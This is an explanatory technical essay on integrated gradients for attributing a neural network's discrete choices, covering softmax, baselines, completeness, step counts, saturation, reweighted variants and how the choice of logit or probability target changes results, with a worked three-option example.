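# Integrated gradients for explaining a neural network's discrete choices

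## What it means to explain a network's choice

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It compares the network's output on the actual input with its output on a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, three researchers at Google, first described the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and set out its theory in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which remains the usual starting point.

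Many networks choose from a fixed set of options. An image classifier picks from a list of object names. A language model picks the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, and a prompt can narrow the options much further. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, small language models labeled a text with one of two words, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Researchers also train networks to predict which of several alternatives a person will pick. In each case, someone may want to know which parts of the input led to the output.

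### From input to choice

A network is a function from numbers to numbers. An image is represented by the brightness values of its pixels, and a sentence by embeddings, one vector of numbers for each token. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one raw score per option, called the option's logit. A logit can be negative and has no fixed range, so a logit of 3 means little without the logits of the other options.

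The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$ and $p_k$ is its choice probability. The formula entered neural networks in 1989, when Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms*, recommended it for classifiers. He wanted outputs that were all positive and summed to one, and the exponentials and the division guarantee both. The function also keeps the options in the same order, and it is smooth, which is why Bridle called it a soft version of picking the maximum. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the division.

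From here on, the example is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three options, A, B and C. The actual input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

| Option | Logit | Logit at baseline | Probability at baseline | Logit at input | Probability at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.705 |
| B | $2x_1$ | 0 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.260 |
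| C | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.035 |

(To four places the last column reads 0.7054, 0.2595 and 0.0351; the table rounds so that the figures still add up to one.)

At the input, the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so A's probability is 20.09 divided by 28.47, or 0.705. B's logit rises from 0 to 2, but its probability falls from a third to about a quarter because A's logit rises by more. Every choice probability depends on every logit, so a feature can raise an option's logit and still lower its probability.

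Bridle describes two common ways to turn probabilities into a single choice. One takes the option with the largest output, which in the example is always A. The other draws at random, giving each option a chance equal to its probability, so it picks A about seven times in ten.

Neither rule's output is well suited to being explained directly. The first rule outputs a label, which stays the same across large regions of inputs and then jumps where two options tie. The second rule's output depends partly on chance. Attribution methods therefore explain a number that the choice is based on, such as the logit or probability of the option in question. This number is called the target, and which number is used matters more than it may seem.

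Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that a classifier has one output to explain, whereas a language model produces a series of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. In his example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" help to predict that "noir" comes next, while the English word "black" accounts for what "noir" means. An analyst explaining "noir" therefore also has to decide whether to explain why it comes next or where its meaning comes from, and Nguyen argues that this choice cannot be made from the scores.

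### Slopes and shares

The gradient is the obvious way to measure a feature's effect. For a single feature, it is the slope at the current input, meaning the rate at which the target changes as that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. For many features, it is the list of these slopes. Deep-learning software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, since training relies on the same calculation.

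In the example, the target is the probability of A and the starting input is $(1, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.0005, a slope of 0.050. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises it by about 0.0021, a slope of 0.208.

An attribution, unlike a slope, divides a change in output among the inputs, so that each feature gets a signed amount in the same units as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues formally define it as a list of numbers, one for each feature, giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. Features with positive numbers raised the target, and those with negative numbers lowered it.

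In a linear model, each feature's share of the output is its slope times its value. If the output is $3x_1 + 5x_2$ plus a constant, the slopes are 3 and 5 everywhere, and the shares $3x_1$ and $5x_2$ add up to the whole output apart from the constant. Statisticians have long inspected regression models in this way. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the method's inventors on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, presents the method as an attempt to extend this practice to deep networks. The natural first attempt is to multiply each feature's value by its slope at the input, in the hope that the products account for the output there too.

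### Why the slope at the input is not enough

They usually don't. The 2017 paper shows the failure with a network of one variable. It uses the ReLU, a standard building block that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0$ the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so $f$ is 0. As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, $f$ increases by the same amount. Beyond $x = 1$ the ReLU's input is negative and its output is zero, so $f$ stays at 1. If the input goes from 0 to 2, the output therefore goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible for all of that change because nothing else changed. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so slope times value assigns $x$ nothing.

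The flat stretch is an example of saturation, which occurs on a large scale in real classifiers. In the blog post's example, Google's Inception network labels a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying every pixel by its slope and adding up the products gives 0.000046, which accounts for almost none of the score. The pixels with the largest products lie below a bridge, well away from the boat.

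In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether those pixels really do matter to the network in some way that people find strange. They used another photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. The pixels with the steepest slopes were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers set those regions to black, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the label did not depend on them. One photograph would be weak evidence, but they also took thirty random images and dimmed each one step by step to black. In all thirty, the score of the winning class levelled off as brightness increased, and in most it did so by a fifth of full brightness.

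Part of this comes from the softmax, whose output changes little once a probability is close to one. According to *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), the softmax multiplies the slope of the winning option's own logit by $p(1-p)$, leaving aside the terms from the other logits. For the fireboat this factor is about 0.00004, so the softmax alone could produce most of the shrinkage on that image. But it can't be the only cause, because the 2016 experiment found that the logits and the outputs of the layers in between flatten as well. The researchers guessed that slopes fade once a network has learned a feature well, because a typical input then lies far from any point where the decision would change. If that is right, better training won't fix the problem, and the slope will tend to be least informative where the network is most confident.

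The three-option network has a milder form of the same problem. At the input, the slopes of A's probability are 0.050 for $x_1$ and 0.208 for $x_2$. Both features equal 1, so multiplying each slope by its feature's value leaves it unchanged, and the products sum to 0.257 (computed from unrounded slopes). This is less than the actual rise from baseline to input, which is 0.372. At the baseline, both slopes are 0.222, so the same calculation gives 0.444, which is more than the actual rise.

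The relative importance of the features also depends on where the slopes are measured. The features look equally important at the baseline, but $x_2$ looks four times as important as $x_1$ at the input. Feature $x_1$ adds the same amount to the logits of A and B, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering C's. At the input $(1, 1)$, C's probability is already down to 0.035, so $x_1$ can raise A's probability only slightly there. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

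### Why there has to be a point of comparison

That route needs a starting point. A method that had none and divided the whole 0.705 among the features would credit them with too much. With both features at zero, A already has a probability of one third, because the three options are equally likely. The features can account only for the remaining 0.372, and we can calculate that figure only by subtracting A's probability at a second input.

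A more general reason, which Sundararajan and colleagues give in the 2017 paper, is that people who blame an outcome on a cause consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. A network needs a number for every input feature, so a feature can't be left out directly. The baseline supplies a number to use in its place. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes the baseline as a way to model a feature's absence, which is a clear idea in game theory, where a player either joins a coalition or stays out, but much less clear for a pixel.

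Both of the approaches above seem to have no baseline but, according to the blog post, have a hidden one. Multiplying coefficients by values in a linear model compares the input with an input that has no features. Taking the slope at a point compares the input with a nearly identical copy. Where the output is flat, that copy is too close to the input for the comparison to show how the output reached its value.

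Research on human explanation reaches a similar conclusion. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a survey of that research by Tim Miller, who concluded that people's explanations answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is an event that happened and Q is one that did not. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to grading software that gives an essay a B+. Comparing the essay with those that got an A-, the next grade up, explains the grade better than comparing it with all essays.

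They also measured how much the choice of comparison group changes the attributions, using Shapley values, a method from game theory that also divides an output difference among features. Their model estimated the risk that a borrower would default, and it gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Measured against all applications, the applicant's credit score and income each received an attribution of 0.00. Measured against accepted applications only, each received 0.02, out of a total difference of 0.23. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times (0.10 and then 0.11), but an applicant who saw only the first set of figures would conclude that income had played no part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about integrated gradients, where the baseline determines what the attribution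 measures.

A's probability rises by 0.372 from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input. The question is how much of that rise is due to $x_1$ and how much to $x_2$.

Switching on one feature at a time does not quite divide the rise in A's probability between the features. Setting $x_1$ to 1 and leaving $x_2$ at 0 raises the probability by 0.135, and doing the reverse raises it by 0.243. These add up to 0.378, slightly more than the rise from switching on both, because the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

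## How the attribution is computed and checked

Integrated gradients splits the rise of 0.372 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ by moving both features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adding up each feature's effect on A's probability along the way.

### The formula

Let $F$ be the target, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ as

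$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ gives the position on the path, from the baseline at 0 to the input at 1. At 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. The expression inside the integral is the slope of the target with respect to feature $i$ at that position. Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length one, the integral is the average of these slopes. The factor in front is the distance the feature travels, so the attribution is the average slope times that distance. The method that failed on the fireboat used the slope at a single point.

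The one-variable network from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows the difference. On the path from 0 to 2, its slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

The formula also assigns zero attribution to any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input, however steeply the output changes with that feature.

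### Why the attributions add up

The attributions always sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and the proof is short. Let $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the point at position $\alpha$, and treat the target along the path as a function of $\alpha$ alone. As $\alpha$ increases, all the features move at once, and feature $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the target changes:

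$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, each $x_i - x'_i$ is a constant and comes out of its integral, which leaves exactly the attributions:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

A ReLU network has kinks, where its slope jumps. The proof still holds if the path crosses them at isolated points, because single points add nothing to an integral. The proof would fail if $F$ itself jumped, which is another reason not to use the chosen label as the target.

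### The computation step by step

For most networks nobody can solve the integral on paper, so software replaces it with an average over a finite number of points, $m$. The procedure is:

1. Choose the target, the baseline and $m$.
2. Build the intermediate inputs $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Run each of them through the network and compute the gradient of the target with a backward pass. The target belongs to the same option throughout, even at points where the network would pick another one.
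4. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Add up the attributions that belong to one unit. In a language model, each number in a token's embedding gets its own attribution, and their sum is the token's score. In a color image, the same goes for the three color values of a pixel.
7. Compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

Adding the components of a token's attribution vector in step 6 preserves completeness and the sign. Some analysts take the vector's length instead, which preserves neither. The intermediate inputs don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

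In the three-option network, both features equal $\alpha$ all along the path, so the logits are $3\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and 0. Differentiating the softmax gives A's probability a slope of $2p_A p_C$ in $x_1$ and $p_A(1 - p_A)$ in $x_2$. The first slope contains $p_C$ because $x_1$, as before, can raise A's probability only by lowering C's.

| Position $\alpha$ | Probability of A | Slope for $x_1$ | Slope for $x_2$ |
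|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.186 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.133 | 0.248 |
| 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.085 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.050 | 0.208 |

The average slopes over the whole path are 0.135 for $x_1$ and 0.237 for $x_2$. Both features change by 1 along the path, so these averages are also the attributions, and they add up to 0.372 as they should. Feature $x_2$ accounts for about 64% of the rise and $x_1$ for about 36%. At the input alone, $x_2$ had looked four times as important as $x_1$.

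With only four steps, the procedure averages the last four rows of the table and gets 0.113 and 0.234. The total is 0.347, about 7% too low. Most of the shortfall is in $x_1$, whose slope falls all along the path, so the slope at the end of each step is lower than the average over that step. Taking more steps reduces the error, as does sampling each step at its midpoint or averaging the slopes at its two ends (the trapezoidal rule).

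| Rule | Gradients needed | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step, 4 steps | 4 | 0.113 | 0.234 | 0.347 | 6.7% |
| End of each step, 20 steps | 20 | 0.131 | 0.236 | 0.367 | 1.3% |
| End of each step, 100 steps | 100 | 0.134 | 0.237 | 0.371 | 0.3% |
| Trapezoidal, 4 steps | 5 | 0.135 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.4% |
| Midpoint, 4 steps | 4 | 0.135 | 0.237 | 0.373 | 0.2% |

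Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding. The midpoint rule with four points is slightly more accurate here than the endpoint rule with a hundred. The more accurate rules work well because the slopes in this network change smoothly. In a deep network, they usually change much less smoothly.

### How many steps a real network needs

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result to within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference in the target between the input and the baseline, and to add steps if they don't.

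Practice seems to have changed little since. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) used 200 steps for every path-based method they compared and described this as standard. Two hundred passes through a network are manageable for a single explanation, but testing the method takes many more. Myana and colleagues calculate that checking 100 images with 50 slightly altered copies of each takes a million passes.

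For some networks, we can compute the integral exactly instead of approximating it. A network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs is piecewise linear, so along a straight line its gradient stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to find all the switching points, layer by layer. We can then take one gradient from each segment between these points, weight it by the segment's length, and add up the results to get the exact integral. The method works for logits but not for choice probabilities, because the softmax is not piecewise linear.

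Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact attributions to measure the error in the usual approximation. For three networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they computed exact attributions for every test image against a black baseline. They then computed approximate ones, using enough steps for the total to roughly match the difference in the target, as the 2017 advice recommends. The approximate attributions were off by an average of 25%, 24% and 45% for the three networks.

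Using the slope at the start of each step, the three networks took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps to get consistently within 5% of the exact values, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule reduced these averages to 92, 92 and 223, although it did worse on some images for every network. The range of 20 to 300 steps therefore seems reasonable for these small networks, but its low end looks too low. The exact calculation needed between about 2,600 and 14,000 gradients per image, so it is more useful for choosing a step count on a sample of inputs than for routine use.

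### What the completeness check can catch

The total can be nearly right even when the attributions are off by a quarter, because errors in individual features can cancel in the sum. In an extreme case from the three-option network, a single gradient taken at $\alpha = 0.536$ gives 0.126 for $x_1$ and 0.246 for $x_2$. These add up to 0.372, so the completeness gap is practically zero, yet $x_1$ is 7% too low and $x_2$ is 4% too high. Every smooth path has a point where a single gradient gives the correct total, because the target's rate of change must equal its average somewhere along the path. With thousands of pixels, errors can cancel in far more ways.

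A large gap is therefore a reliable sign of a problem, such as too few steps or a mistake in the code (taking the gradient of the wrong option, for example). A small gap is weaker evidence that the attributions are right, because a step count can give an accurate result by luck. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a case where five steps gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a poor one. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the individual attributions change is a sensible further test.

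An attribution can be calculated perfectly and still be a poor explanation. The proof of completeness assumes only that calculus applies to the network, so completeness holds even for an untrained network with random weights or a badly chosen baseline. Other ways of dividing the change can pass the same check. An analyst who gave each feature half of the 0.372 would have a gap of zero without having looked at the network's slopes.

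### Flat stretches of the path

Averaging over a path was meant to get away from the flat region around the input, but the path runs through that region too. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, a paper from Facebook AI, tested the effect of this and found that it can matter substantially, even though the target hardly changes in that region and so leaves almost no change to divide.

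Split IG keeps only the early part of the integrated gradients integral. For each image, it cuts the integral at the first point on the path where the target logit has made 90% of its total change. By completeness, the attributions from before the cut must sum to 90% of the change, and those from after it to 10%. The experiments used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers, with the logit of the labeled class as the target and an all-zero baseline.

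| Network | Average cut point ($\alpha$) | Size of late part relative to early | Similarity of early part to full result | Similarity of late part to full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Size here means the length of the attribution vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Inception-v3, the late part accounts for only a tenth of the total change in the logit, but its attributions are about two and a half times as large as the early ones. The final map mostly resembles the late part, and the early and late parts have a similarity of only 0.26. With the cut at 99% of the change, the late part is still larger in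 Inception-v3, at 1.57 times the early part, but no longer in VGG-19.

This happens because the late attributions mostly cancel when summed. If we add up absolute values, the ratio of late to early attributions for Inception-v3 is 2.54. In an image with exactly that ratio, the early attributions sum to 0.9 of the change, so their absolute values total at least 0.9. The absolute values of the late attributions therefore total at least 2.3, but the attributions themselves sum to only 0.1, so more than 95% of that total cancels. Individual gradients were smaller in magnitude in the flat region than during the rise, but they stayed well above zero, and the flat region took up most of the path.

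The same thing happens to B's probability in the three-option network, on a smaller scale. Along the path from the baseline to the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, B's probability starts at 0.333, never goes above 0.346 and ends at 0.331. Yet $x_1$ gets an attribution of $+0.074$ and $x_2$ gets $-0.076$. Throughout the path, $x_1$ shifts probability away from C and partly to B, while $x_2$ shifts probability from B to A. Both effects are real, so I would not call either attribution a mistake.

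Large opposing attributions in a flat region are therefore not arithmetic errors. To test whether they help identify the pixels that matter, the researchers set pixels to zero, first from the highest attribution to the lowest and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early part alone, 0.249 with the full method and 0.157 with the late part alone. The order was the same on the other two networks, and the early part scored 11% to 17% higher than the full method across the three. The early attributions also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the image.

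The improvement is modest, and the evidence comes from three image networks of similar design with one baseline. Still, the researchers' advice to plot both the target and the size of its gradient along the path takes almost no extra work to follow. If the target levels off early while the gradients stay large, the full result is worth comparing with Split IG.

### Methods that reweight the path

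Split IG gives full weight to every step before the cut and none to the steps after it. Two methods from 2026 weight the steps differently, and one of them gives later steps more weight than earlier ones.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that a single baseline is arbitrary. It averages the integrated gradients computed from many starting points, chosen at random on the line between the baseline and the input. The slope at each position counts only for starting points that lie before it, so slopes near the input count more often. If the starting points are spread evenly, this is equivalent to multiplying the slope at position $\alpha$ by $\alpha$. A single weighted sum can then replace the random sampling, with the same amount of computation as the ordinary method.

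Ordinary completeness no longer holds, because the attributions now sum to the target's value at the input minus its average along the path. For A's probability, that sum is $0.705 - 0.537 = 0.168$, not the rise of 0.372 that we set out to explain. Of this 0.168, $x_1$ gets 0.052 and $x_2$ gets 0.117 (the two add up exactly before rounding).

The new weights are claimed to make attributions more stable. If the gradients contain random noise that is independent from point to point, the weights cut the variance of an attribution to a third, which Kamalov and colleagues confirm by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three simple formulas. But the weights also shrink the attributions. In a linear model, they halve every attribution while reducing the typical size of the noise only to 58% of what it was, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution than before. The method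 also gives the most weight to the part of the path near the input, the part that ranked pixels worst in the Facebook experiments. There is little reason to prefer the method without a test on trained networks.

The method of Myana and colleagues leaves the steps alone and changes how each one is shared out. At each step they measure how much the target actually changed, and they divide that amount among the features with these weights:

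$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how evenly the change is spread across features. The weights are positive and sum to one, so if the target barely changes during a step, each feature receives almost no attribution from that step. This prevents large opposing attributions from building up where the target is flat. Completeness also holds exactly for any number of steps, so the completeness check can no longer show that too few steps were used.

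The drawback is that, within a step, every feature gets an amount of the same sign. In the three-option network, $x_1$ raises B's probability at every point of the path to $(1, 1)$, but that probability falls by 0.074 overall. With $\tau = 3$, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend for their image networks, each feature gets about $-0.037$, so $x_1$'s attribution has the wrong sign. The same setting divides A's rise almost equally, into 0.185 and 0.187, because the squared slopes are tiny compared with $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ would separate the features better, so $\tau$ has to suit the scale of the gradients.

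On six ImageNet classifiers, the method did well in tests that add or remove pixels in order of attribution. On one of them, ViT-Base, it scored 0.693 for adding pixels, against 0.535 for integrated gradients. But an earlier method that directly weights features by their squared slopes scored 0.692, so the new formula added very little on this measure.

The gains in stability look much larger, with small changes to the image moving ResNet101's attributions about 8,000 times less than with integrated gradients. Much of that difference is probably due to scale, because the improvement is about 28 times on a measure that adjusts for the size of the attributions. A method can also become more stable simply by spreading attributions evenly, since a map that gave every pixel the same share would barely change. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that low noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation,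 and they found that the pixel tests gave the best results at an intermediate value of $\tau$.

Restoring the sign of each slope produced maps that overlapped better with the outlines of the objects but did worse in the pixel tests on all six networks. On ViT-Base, the score for adding pixels fell from 0.693 to 0.412. The lower scores are a drawback for an analyst who needs the sign to tell which features counted against an option.

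### Does the method fail on flat paths?

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, make a more basic objection. They argue that if the whole path lies in a flat region, integrated gradients assigns nothing to features that clearly influence the output. Their example is the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

with the baseline at $(-1, -1)$ and the input at $(0, 0)$. The ReLU receives a negative number all along the path, so every slope is zero and so is every attribution. Yet moving the input to $(2.1, 0)$ would raise the output to 0.1.

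The calculation is right, but it doesn't show a failure of the method. The output stays at 0 along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so there is no change to divide between the features, and zero is the correct attribution for both. With $(2.1, 0)$ as the input instead, the path crosses the kink shortly before its end. Feature $x_1$ then gets 0.076 and $x_2$ gets 0.024, which add up to the full change of 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues themselves note that a path across the kink would give positive attributions.

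The argument extends to smooth functions, where the slopes along a path may be tiny without being exactly zero. Completeness limits this problem, because the method can't give every feature an attribution near zero when the target has changed a lot. If every slope on the path is tiny, the target has hardly changed between the baseline and the input, unless the features moved very far.

Completeness guarantees only the sum of the attributions. A path can be flat because every slope is near zero, as in the ReLU example, or because large slopes cancel, as they do for B's probability. The Facebook experiments found a great deal of cancellation in real image networks, and the flat part of the path contributed too much to the attributions. Pramanik and colleagues worry that it contributes too little.

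Their own method, HETA, adds a measure of curvature (how quickly the slopes change) and a measure of how much the prediction shifts when a token is masked. Neither would help with their example, because an inactive ReLU has no curvature, and masking a feature by setting it to zero changes nothing when both features are already zero.

They also report that integrated gradients did badly on their own benchmark, which rewards a method for attributing to the passage that contains the answer to a question. On the language model GPT-J it scored $-0.34$, against 4.80 for HETA. These figures are hard to interpret because, under the published definition, the attributions for each text sum to one, so a method like HETA, whose attributions are never negative, could not score more than 1. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the paths were flat, so a low score doesn't show whether flatness was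 the cause.

A network may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero, because a larger change in that feature might alter the output. To check, an analyst has to make the change and run the network again.

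## Which output to attribute: probability, logit or a comparison of options

So far the target has been A's probability. The same procedure works for A's logit, the logarithm of its probability, or the difference between A and another option. In the three-option network, the choice of target changes which feature appears to have mattered more.

### Why the choice itself won't do

The most direct target would be the choice itself, written as 1 when the network picks A and 0 otherwise. If the network always picks the option with the largest logit, this number changes only at ties, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients assigns zero to every feature.

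Suppose the path starts at $(1, -1)$, where A's logit is 1 and B's is 2, and ends at $(1, 1)$, where A's is 3 and B's is 2. The network's choice switches from B to A halfway along, when $x_2$ passes zero. An output that is 1 when the network picks A and 0 when it picks B therefore rises from 0 to 1. Only $x_2$ has changed, but its attribution is zero because the output's slope is zero on both sides of the switch.

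When a network chooses at random, it can pick different options for the same input, so the input cannot explain why two runs differ. The input determines only the probabilities, so an attribution can explain only those. Language models often draw tokens at a "temperature", a constant that divides the logits before the softmax. The relevant probability is then the one computed from the divided logits.

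### How the softmax brings in the rivals

Raising option $k$'s logit, $z_k$, increases both the top and the bottom of its softmax fraction, while raising a rival's logit $z_j$ increases only the bottom. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k(1 - p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_k\,p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

A feature usually affects several logits at once, so the chain rule adds up these effects:

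$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum on the right is the average slope of all the logits, with each option weighted by its probability. A feature therefore raises an option's probability only if it raises that option's logit faster than this average. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, highlight the extreme case, in which a feature raises every logit at the same rate. Such a feature has no effect on any probability, however high that rate is.

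Feature $x_1$ comes close to this at the input $(1, 1)$. It raises the logits of A and B at a rate of 2 and doesn't change C's. A and B together have 96.5% of the probability, so the probability-weighted average of the logits' slopes is 1.93. The slope of A's logit is only 0.07 above that average, and multiplying this difference by A's probability of 0.705 gives the slope of 0.050 that we found earlier.

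The probabilities always add up to one, so whatever a feature adds to one option it must take from the others. Each feature's attributions therefore sum to zero across the options:

| Option | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.135 | +0.237 | +0.372 |
| B | +0.095 | −0.169 | −0.074 |
| C | −0.230 | −0.068 | −0.298 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows for B and C show where A's gains came from. Feature $x_1$ moved 0.230 of probability from C to A and B, with somewhat more going to A. Feature $x_2$ moved 0.237 to A, mostly from B and the rest from C.

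### Seven targets for one choice

The next table keeps the network, the baseline and the path the same and changes only the target.

| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2 | 1 | 3 | What raised A's raw score? |
| Logit of A minus the mean logit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | What raised A's score relative to the average option's? |
| Probability of A | 0.135 | 0.237 | 0.372 | How much probability did each feature add to A? |
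| Log-probability of A | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 | By what factor did each feature multiply A's probability? |
| Log-odds of A over B and C together | 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 | Why A rather than anything else? |
| Log-odds of A over B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Why A rather than B? |
| Log-odds of A over C | 2 | 1 | 3 | Why A rather than C? |

With A's logit as the target, $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$. With A's probability, $x_2$ matters almost twice as much as $x_1$, and with the log-odds of A over B, $x_1$ doesn't matter at all. All three results are correct. Feature $x_1$ raised A's logit a lot, but it raised B's by the same amount, so it can't explain why A beat B. It does explain two thirds of A's lead over C.

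The logarithmic rows are easier to read after exponentiating. An attribution of 0.29 means $x_1$ multiplied A's probability by 1.33, and 0.46 means $x_2$ multiplied it by 1.59. Multiplying the starting probability of one third by both factors gives 0.705. In the row for A over B, the total of 1 means the ratio of A's probability to B's rose from 1 to 2.72.

At any single input, the gradients of an option's probability $p$, its log-probability and its log-odds against all rivals together have the same direction and differ only in length. The gradient of the log-probability is $1 - p$ times the gradient of the log-odds, and the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times it. When the gradients are integrated along a path, these factors act as weights relative to the log-odds. A probability target gives most weight to positions where $p$ is near one half, and a log-probability target gives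 more weight to positions where the option is still unlikely.

In the example, this changes $x_1$'s share of the total only from 36% to 38%. Lerma and Lucas also saw little difference with log-probabilities in preliminary tests of two image attribution methods. For a language model the difference could be large. Suppose a token's probability is 0.00002 at the baseline, 0.01 halfway along the path and 0.9 at the input. The first half of the path then accounts for about 1% of the rise in probability but 58% of the rise in log-probability. With the probability as the target, features that made the token 500 times more likely in the first half would therefore get very little attribution for it.

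### The case against raw logits

A logit has meaning only relative to the other logits, which is a problem when a single logit is the attribution target. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state the general objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss on any input, because the softmax cancels any term the logits share. But it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function, which could be anything.

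Integrating the gradients doesn't help, because the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function. Subtracting $2x_1$ from all three logits in the example changes A's logit to $x_2$, B's to 0 and C's to $-2x_1$. The probabilities stay the same on every input, but $x_1$'s attribution for A's logit falls from 2 to 0. Subtracting A's own logit from all three would make A's logit zero on every input, so both features would get zero attribution, although A would still win with a probability of 0.705.

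Lerma and Lucas (2023) showed how this could be exploited in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added the same quantity to every logit of VGG19, a widely used image classifier. The quantity was ten times the total activity in the top left corner of a late layer. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activity with the gradients of the target.

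With logits as the target, the altered network's heatmaps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top left corner of the image. With probabilities as the target, the heatmaps didn't change. Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, since the added quantity has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a public model repository could undermine confidence in a model this way, and that nobody would notice from its outputs. They demonstrated this only with Grad-CAM, but the algebra above shows that integrated gradients on a raw logit has the same weakness.

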